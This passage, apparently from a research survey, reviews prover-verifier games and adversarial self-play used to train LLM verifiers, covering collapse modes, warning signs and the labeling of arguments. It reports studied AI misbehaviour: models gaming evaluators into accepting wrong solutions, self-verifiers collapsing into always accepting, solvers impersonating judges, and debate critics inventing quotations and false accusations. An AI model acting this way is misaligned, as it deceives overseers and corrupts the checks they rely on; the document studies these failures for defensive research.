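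The prover can also be too strong. In Li and colleagues' self-play, the model at first almost never recovered from its own corruptions. Their training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that do better than average, so when every attempt fails, none is reinforced. If the model recovers in 1 percent of attempts, only about 8 percent of groups of eight contain a success. Larger groups would help, but they require more computation.

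To solve this, the researchers trained the model on examples of recovery. They showed it the correct passage beside the corrupted one, asked it for a short repair, and then trained it to write that repair when given only the corrupted passage. Repairs by a stronger model, GPT-5, were less suitable because the model being trained assigned them low probability. The researchers estimated that a training example helps in proportion to the probability the model already assigns it.

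*Seirênes* (2026) addresses the imbalance through the reward. Its adversary writes misleading hints and is rewarded according to how much each hint lowers the solver's success rate. If the solver always gets a question right without a hint, and a hint lowers that to 95 percent, the adversary earns a small positive reward. An adversary judged only on whether the solver fails would lose 95 percent of the time. According to the paper, rewarding the adversary this way prevents "one-sided dominance collapse", in which the adversary receives heavy penalties on questions that are too easy for the solver.

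A sneaky prover can keep losing because it has failed to learn or because the verifier has become reliable, so its losses are not always a sign of collapse. Either could explain why the sneaky prover stalled in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, ending the paper's reproduction of the OpenAI game. To tell the two apart, developers could train a new attacker with a different reward, as Kirchner and colleagues did, or test the verifier on natural errors.

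### Flaws that are not flaws

A prover can most easily get a step past a good critic by writing a correct step. Self-Play Critic guards against this with its continuation test. It also trains the prover on failed corruptions, which are altered steps that do not pass the test, as examples of what to avoid. Chen and colleagues tested training without these examples.

| Prover | Altered steps that ruined the solution | Of those, share that fooled the original critic |
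|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 21.5% | 20.6% |
| After one round, without failed corruptions | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| After two rounds, with failed corruptions | 33.6% | 30.3% |

Training without the failed corruptions made the prover worse than it had been at the start. The remaining examples were all real errors, some that the critic had missed and some that it had caught. But the errors that critics miss tend to be slight, so a prover that learns to imitate them may drift toward changes that leave the solution correct. The training data would then contain no examples to correct that drift.

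The two columns together show that before the game, about 4 percent of the prover's attempts both ruined the solution and fooled the critic. After two rounds, the share rose to about 10 percent with failed corruptions and fell to about 2 percent without them. Even the best prover therefore needs about ten attempts to produce one such flaw.

### Loss of variety and oscillation

A prover may also settle on a few tricks, or the prover and verifier may keep adapting to each other without making progress. For example, a verifier that has just learned to reject added discounts may lose the ability to catch subtracted dollars, and the prover can then return to that earlier mistake.

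A simple game shows how such circling can get worse. One player chooses x and wants the product xy to be small, while the other chooses y and wants it to be large. Neither can gain when both numbers are 0. Suppose each player repeatedly moves a small distance in the direction that helps it:

new x = x − 0.1y, and new y = y + 0.1x

Each step multiplies x² + y² by 1.01. The players spiral slowly away from the equilibrium, and after 1,000 steps they are more than a hundred times as far from it as at the start. The optimistic rule that Juneja and colleagues use takes twice the current adjustment and subtracts the previous one. With small steps, this rule makes the players in this game spiral inward.

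Juneja and colleagues tested the rule by removing it from their system. They also tried removing the entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, and then removing both. The table shows the percentage of problems the solver GPT-OSS-20B got right with each verifier.

| Version | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | Printed overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.0 | 73.0 | 90.0 | 85.2 |
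| No entropy bonus | 86.4 | 69.4 | 85.5 | 80.9 |
| No optimistic rule | 84.6 | 67.9 | 83.7 | 79.2 |
| Neither | 83.6 | 67.2 | 82.8 | 78.4 |

The losses are large if taken at face value. Without the optimistic rule, the solver did slightly worse on average than with Tree of Thoughts, which uses no trained verifier. Removing both parts lowered the score by 6.8 points, less than the 10.3-point total from removing each separately, so the two may partly solve the same problem.

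However, on every benchmark, the scores are almost exactly 95 percent of the full system's without the entropy bonus, 93 percent without the optimistic rule, and 92 percent without either. Separate measurements on three benchmarks would seldom line up this closely, so the table is weak evidence for the size of these effects.

The test also measures only the solver's final performance. It doesn't count the kinds of mistake the prover wrote or track whether the players cycled through the same strategies, so it cannot show that either problem caused the losses. The theorem that every possible output keeps some probability doesn't settle this either, because that probability can be tiny.

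A simpler protection against forgetting is to keep old flaws in the verifier's training data, as both Juneja and colleagues and Kirchner and colleagues do, but this does not guarantee steady progress. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, it generally took longer to exploit the verifier in later rounds, but a verifier with one thousandth of the prover's compute later lost some of that gain.

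### When both players profit from bad work

Helpful provers and verifiers are supposed to cooperate, but they can do so in useless ways. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to write programs and judge pairs of its own programs, with no sneaky role. Tests determine which programs are correct, and the model earns a reward as a judge for scoring correct programs near 1 and incorrect ones near 0.

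One reported failure is the "Empty Solution Loop". If training allows pairs in which both programs are wrong, the model can collapse into writing empty or obviously broken programs. These are very easy to judge, so its reward as a judge goes up while its programs become worthless. The reported fix is to train the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program, so a model that writes only empty programs receives no judging reward.

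The judge can also fail on its own, by giving every program a middling score such as 0.5. Singh and colleagues call this the "Safe Bet Collapse", and prevent it by giving no reward for any score more than 0.2 from the truth. They explain that a middling score avoids large errors. But if the reward is 1 minus the distance from the truth, a middling score does not give the highest reward on average. For a program with a 70 percent chance of being correct, a score of 0.5 earns 0.5, while a score of 1 earns 0.7 on average. So the judge probably settles on 0.5 because it has not yet learned to tell good programs from bad ones, or because training favors steady rewards.

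With both repairs, the model's first-attempt solve rate was 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points higher, depending on the benchmark, than that of a model trained only to write programs. This shows that the repaired method works, but not how much each repair contributes.

The risk of collapse is greatest when a model's own verdicts determine its reward. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow instructions and had it check its own responses against a list of requirements. A model with a separate, fixed verifier can raise its reward only by writing responses that the verifier prefers, but one that shares weights with its verifier can also become a more lenient judge. The reward rose during training, but the model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program grades by fixed rules, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent within 400 steps. Dash and colleagues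 call this "always-yes collapse". They counter it by training the verifier on labeled and replayed examples and by penalizing a general rise in acceptance.

A verifier can also end up rejecting everything. *CoVerRL* (2026) tested a combination of two existing methods, in which a model checks and revises its own answers and the majority answer replaces the answer key. The share of correct answers the verifier accepted fell almost to zero, while the share of wrong answers it rejected rose to nearly 100 percent. The model then revised correct answers into wrong ones, and its final accuracy dropped from about 45 percent to almost zero. Later, its first attempts got worse too.

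*CoVerRL* avoids this by training the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, but it also uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the balance may not be the only reason it works. The OpenAI game already balances its pool in this way, but a developer who added many sneaky solutions without adding correct ones would lose that protection.

### Shared weights

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that shared weights cause the helpful prover's drop in accuracy at the end of each round. Kim and Lee saw the same late decline when they reproduced the game with other models.

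The decline did not appear in their own solver-translator game, although the faithful and sneaky translators also share a network, so shared weights are not enough to cause it. The faithful translator has an easier task because it only has to keep an answer the solver has already found, and interference that disrupts problem-solving may not disrupt copying. Training a helpful prover alone against the same verifier would show how much of the decline comes from the sneaky role.

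Li and colleagues' results also suggest that sharing weights need not be harmful. Their model plays both roles, yet its accuracy on uncorrupted problems often improved. The two roles may conflict less in their setup, though, because the corrupting role rewrites a short passage and never has to solve a whole problem incorrectly.

In the OpenAI game, the reset after each round keeps the damage from building up. Separate networks for the two provers would avoid the conflict but would require training and storing a second large model. They might also make role separation worse, since nothing would keep the two styles similar.

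### Warning signs during a run

The most general warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while accuracy falls. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learns from an evaluator's answers to questions about its work, such as whether a solution is correct. When training continued long after accuracy had stopped improving, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Its reasoning also became formulaic and disconnected from the problems.

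Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1 percent of the problems prevented the collapse. Stopping training early would also have prevented it, but would have left the evaluator just as easy to fool.

Rising reward with falling accuracy is a sign of collapse only for the helpful prover and the verifier, because it is the intended result for a sneaky prover. Developers can follow the rest of the game with other measurements, but each can mislead.

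| Measurement | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the sneaky prover needs to fool each new verifier | The number falls from round to round | A number that rises without limit may mean a reliable verifier or a prover that has stopped learning |
| Share of flaws that fool the verifier | Close to 0 or 100 percent | A low share is also the goal of training |
| Small classifier's score at telling the provers apart | Stays close to 1 | A score near 0.5 is also possible if the sneaky prover writes correct solutions |
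| Share of attempted flaws that are real errors | Falls during training | A faulty labeling rule can make harmless changes count as errors |
| Verifier's acceptance of correct and of wrong solutions, measured separately | Both rise or both fall toward an extreme | The rates are comparable over time only on a fixed set of solutions |
| Helpful prover's accuracy | Falls while its reward rises | It dips at the end of each round even in successful OpenAI runs |

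None of these has an established threshold. The 13.2 and 32.5 percent figures in Self-Play Critic come from one system, and a game with more varied flaws might work at a lower rate.

None of these measurements directly shows whether the verifier is getting better at catching natural errors. To measure that, developers need a fixed set of natural errors that neither player trains on. New examples from the game are not enough, since the small critic in *TraceForge* did well on new pairs while relying on shortcuts. Self-Play Critic's newest critic was winning almost 87 percent of its games just before training on those games made it worse, and only the test on natural errors showed the decline.

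A developer who uses a set of natural errors to decide when to stop training or which opponent to choose needs a second, untouched set to measure how good the verifier is. Chen and colleagues used ProcessBench to compare their two ways of running the second round, kept the better one, and reported its ProcessBench score of 77.7 percent as a main finding. That score is probably slightly too high as a result.

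## Arguments and other work without an answer key

Training should reward a sneaky prover only for wrong work, so it needs a way to establish that the work is wrong. Arithmetic problems have answer keys and programs have tests, but arguments have neither. An invalid argument can reach a true conclusion, and a valid one can rest on a premise that informed people dispute. An argument taken from an essay may also be flawed before the prover changes anything.

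No published study appears to have trained a sneaky prover on philosophical arguments. The closest evidence comes from games that train critics, including dishonest ones, and from attempts to get experts to agree about arguments and research proposals.

### How a wrong label reverses the lesson

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. Nearly everyone would call this argument sound: making animals suffer for entertainment is wrong, and dogfighting makes animals suffer for entertainment, so dogfighting is wrong.

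A prover could keep the conclusion and change the premises:

- *The reversed version:* Everything wrong causes suffering. Dogfighting causes suffering. So dogfighting is wrong. This is invalid, because the same reasoning would condemn dentistry.
- *The harm version:* Any act that does more harm than good is wrong. Dogfighting does more harm than good. So dogfighting is wrong. This is valid, but people who think a promise can bind even when keeping it does slightly more harm than good will reject the first premise.

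A key that covered only conclusions would mark all three arguments correct. Other ways of labeling them fail differently.

| What the prover writes | How the developer labels it | Label | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reversed version | By its conclusion | Correct | The prover loses reward for a real flaw, and the verifier learns to accept it |
| The harm version | By asking someone who rejects the premise | Wrong | The prover earns reward for an argument that may be sound, and the verifier learns to reject it |
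| The original, as a change to an essay that used the reversed version | By counting every change as a flaw | Wrong | The prover earns reward for repairing an argument, and the verifier learns to reject the repair |

The labeling rules for mathematical steps need a trusted reference or a known final answer, so they don't help here. A developer could avoid disputed premises by labeling only whether an argument is valid, but people often leave premises unstated. "Dogfighting causes suffering, so it is wrong" is valid or invalid depending on what the reader fills in.

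Having a strong model do the labelling can also fail. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains hand-rated criticisms of short texts on philosophy, politics and AI safety. One text is a supposed derivation of an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because that premise only reports a belief. The "ought" comes in with the second premise, since her beliefs can't all be true unless Bertie really ought to marry Madeline.

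Three experts gave the objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. If Opus 4 supplied the labels, a verifier would lose reward for identifying the mistake.

### Inventing errors in correct work

*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the Critic-Discernment Game, which puts the falsehood in the criticism instead of the solution. A prover solves a mathematics problem and then receives a criticism. A helpful critic points out the mistake if the solution is wrong, and a misleading critic invents one if it is right. The prover must decide whether to change its answer without knowing which critic it is facing.

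The helpful critic gets a reward of 1 when the prover corrects a wrong answer, and the misleading critic gets 1 when the prover abandons a correct one. The prover gets 1 for ending with the correct answer, plus a bonus if its first answer was also correct. For each new round, Wang and colleagues trained the misleading critic only on criticisms that had fooled the prover more than 75 percent of the time, so training shaped the errors it invents.

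After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B solved 51.7 percent of MATH500, up from 49.4 percent. Its accuracy at judging single steps of its own solutions to these problems rose from 55.4 to 67.5 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent.

The misleading critic accounts for only part of this. On F1, a score that combines missed errors and false alarms, the model rose from 64.4 to 71.4 after training with both critics and to 68.9 with the helpful critic alone. With about 400 test steps, chance could explain the 2.5-point difference. The two critics may matter more as a pair. When Wang and colleagues asked models to recheck their MATH500 answers, accuracy rose by 1.4 points after training with both critics, but fell by 0.5 with only the helpful critic and by 3.0 with only the misleading one. They argue that a prover trained with only one kind of critic learns either to trust all criticism or to ignore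 it.

The game still needs an answer key, because the key determines which critic the prover faces. The game also assumes that a solution with the right answer contains no mistakes, so if two errors cancel out, a criticism that correctly identifies one of them counts as misleading. The game could not begin with the harm version of the dogfighting argument, because an objection about promises is helpful if the premise is false and misleading otherwise, and no answer key shows whether the premise is true.

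### Checking one claim at a time

*RLAC* (2025) checks a text against one criterion instead of judging the whole text. A generator writes the text, a critic names one criterion that the text probably fails, and an outside validator checks only that criterion. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the text fails, and the generator gets a reward of 1 if it passes. If the critic always found a failed criterion when there was one, the validator would not need to check the others.

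For short biographies, the validator compared the disputed fact with Wikipedia. The share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B rose from 65.3 to 88.9 percent, with 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7 percent with 439,000 checks. In programming, where the critic proposed test cases, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 55.1 to 56.6. Ordinary training on test results used about eleven times as many problems and reached 55.9.

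The generator in this system is trained to be correct, so the critic learns to find natural errors rather than deliberate ones. Training the critic mattered, even though a frozen critic gave a smaller model a slightly higher share of correct facts (82.5 percent, compared with 81.7). The share was higher partly because the model wrote less, with about 18 correct facts per biography instead of 22. The generator learned to avoid what the frozen critic looked for, and eventually about 81 percent of the facts that critic challenged were correct, compared with about 60 percent for the trained one.

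The method depends on the validator. When its verdicts were random, the smaller model's share of correct facts slipped from 61.9 to 60.7 percent.

A validator could settle some criticisms of an argument. For example, the dentistry example proves a critic right that the conclusion of the reversed version doesn't follow. But no Wikipedia page would settle whether the first premise of the harm version is false. *RLAC* therefore makes the labeling problem smaller but doesn't solve it for disputed premises.

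### Training debaters to persuade a judge

Debate training needs no answer key, because the reward depends only on a judge's verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model both to solve hard mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) A weaker model with fixed weights judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

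The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell as the solver learned tricks such as impersonating the judge. Training with an answer key reached 77.3 percent.

The critic received the same reward for a persuasive false claim as for pointing out a real mistake. With the ordinary judge, it pointed out skipped steps but also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the judge was weakened, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every exchange.

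A judge's verdict is thus enough to train a model to write unsound criticism. But to train the judge to resist that criticism, a developer would first have to separate it from sound criticism, which can't be done from the verdict alone.

The same experiments show that a sneaky prover trained without an answer key can drift toward correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers but rewarded it for convincing the judge. It obeyed at first, then learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. This drift could be weaker in philosophy, where the most persuasive argument may not be sound, and nobody could measure it without labels.

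Whether a critic helps also depends on what the judge can check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested untrained debaters on programming problems and abstract puzzles. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge also checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

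Legal argument is closer to philosophy. In *ASP2LJ* (2025), simulated lawyers revise their arguments using feedback from a subjective quality score and submit the version that scores highest. Such a score could measure how convincing a sneaky prover's argument is, but training the prover would still require a separate label for unsoundness.

### How far experts agree

Without an answer key, the labels have to come from people. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well experienced researchers agree about proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then compared the resulting preferences with those of researchers who had not been in the same discussion.

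| Preferences | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final test | 77% |

Two researchers choosing at random would agree half the time, so the unfiltered preferences contain almost no shared judgment. Discussion alone did not improve them. The final test includes only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, so the 77 percent estimate describes unusually clear cases. A more standard measure gives 83 percent but covers only 50 of the pairs.

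If two researchers make mistakes equally often and independently, 77 percent agreement means each is right about 87 percent of the time, and 53 percent agreement means each is right about 62 percent of the time.

Even at the smaller error rate, mislabeled arguments would make up a much larger share of those that earn a sneaky prover its reward. Suppose experts label 100 arguments unsound, but 13 are actually sound, and the verifier judges 90 percent of all arguments correctly. It accepts about 12 of the 13 sound arguments and 9 of the 87 unsound ones, so more than half of the arguments that earn the prover its reward are sound. A better verifier would make that share larger.

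These figures may not carry over to arguments, because preferring one research proposal to another is different from finding a flaw. In the discussions, 23 percent of disagreements came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalize, and 21 percent from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. Another 17 percent came from misreading, which more time might fix. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal.

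Cooper and colleagues found that raters agreed more when they rated arguments instead of conclusions. People who disagree about utilitarianism, for example, may still agree that an objection to it is strong. In the main check, four to six people rated each of up to 52 criticisms on scales from 0 to 1. Each rater's scores initially differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13. After seven to eight hours of meetings, they differed by 0.06 to 0.07, and only three large disagreements remained. One was about how to interpret a text, which was also the most common source of trouble elsewhere.

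This is the best evidence that reliable labels for arguments are possible, although people who have talked for hours no longer give independent ratings. The ratings also still contain some noise. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), which describes a larger version of the collection, estimates that an ideal judge would score only about 85 out of 100 against the ratings.

Such labels take a long time to produce. Rating a criticism of a short text took 5 to 15 minutes. Self-Play Critic trained its prover on 6,000 examples per round. Labeling that many at ten minutes each would take 1,000 hours, not counting any discussion.

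Model judges are cheaper, but their verdicts can depend heavily on the prompt. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests judgments of research ideas, Llama-3.3-70B recognized only 5.4 percent of the proposals that experts had rated low. A harsher prompt raised this to 55.6 percent, but the share of good proposals it recognized fell from 100 to 74.4 percent.

### Planted or learned flaws in arguments

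The case for planting flaws is stronger for arguments than for mathematics, because arguments have no answer key and whoever inserts a flaw knows where it is, as the contractors did with their bugs in code. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) does this with legal arguments. A model writes a lawyer's reply containing a chosen fallacy, such as a false analogy or a false choice between two options, to test whether a simulated judge catches it. The label is correct only if the model committed the fallacy it was asked for. If the flaw was planted in an existing argument, that argument must also have been sound before. Both conditions are easy to check in a three-sentence argument and much harder to check in a long essay.

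A list of fallacies also reflects what its designer expects a verifier to miss. Nobody would have put the mistaken objection to Aunt Dahlia's beliefs on such a list before seeing a strong model accept it. A prover that learns which flaws to write could uncover more weaknesses of this kind. But the people or models labeling the arguments may share those weaknesses, in which case the prover would learn to write arguments that the labelers also misjudge.

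Cooper and colleagues combined some advantages of both without training a prover. They had models write many criticisms, then selected those that the best model judges disagreed about or rated highly, sometimes mistakenly. Experts labeled a hand-picked subset, so the method targeted the judges' weaknesses but still used human labels. The labels were not fully independent of the judges, because the main rater rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest models.

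The researchers' collection of criticisms also carries a risk like role separation. The models' criticisms are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong, so a verifier could do well by recognizing who wrote a criticism.

Training could also require a sneaky prover to state its flaw privately with each argument. For the reversed version, it would submit the dentistry example. An expert would check that one claim instead of judging the whole argument, and the prover would earn nothing for a flaw the expert could not confirm. This would make it harder to earn reward for sound arguments, although it would also exclude any flaw the prover can write but not explain.
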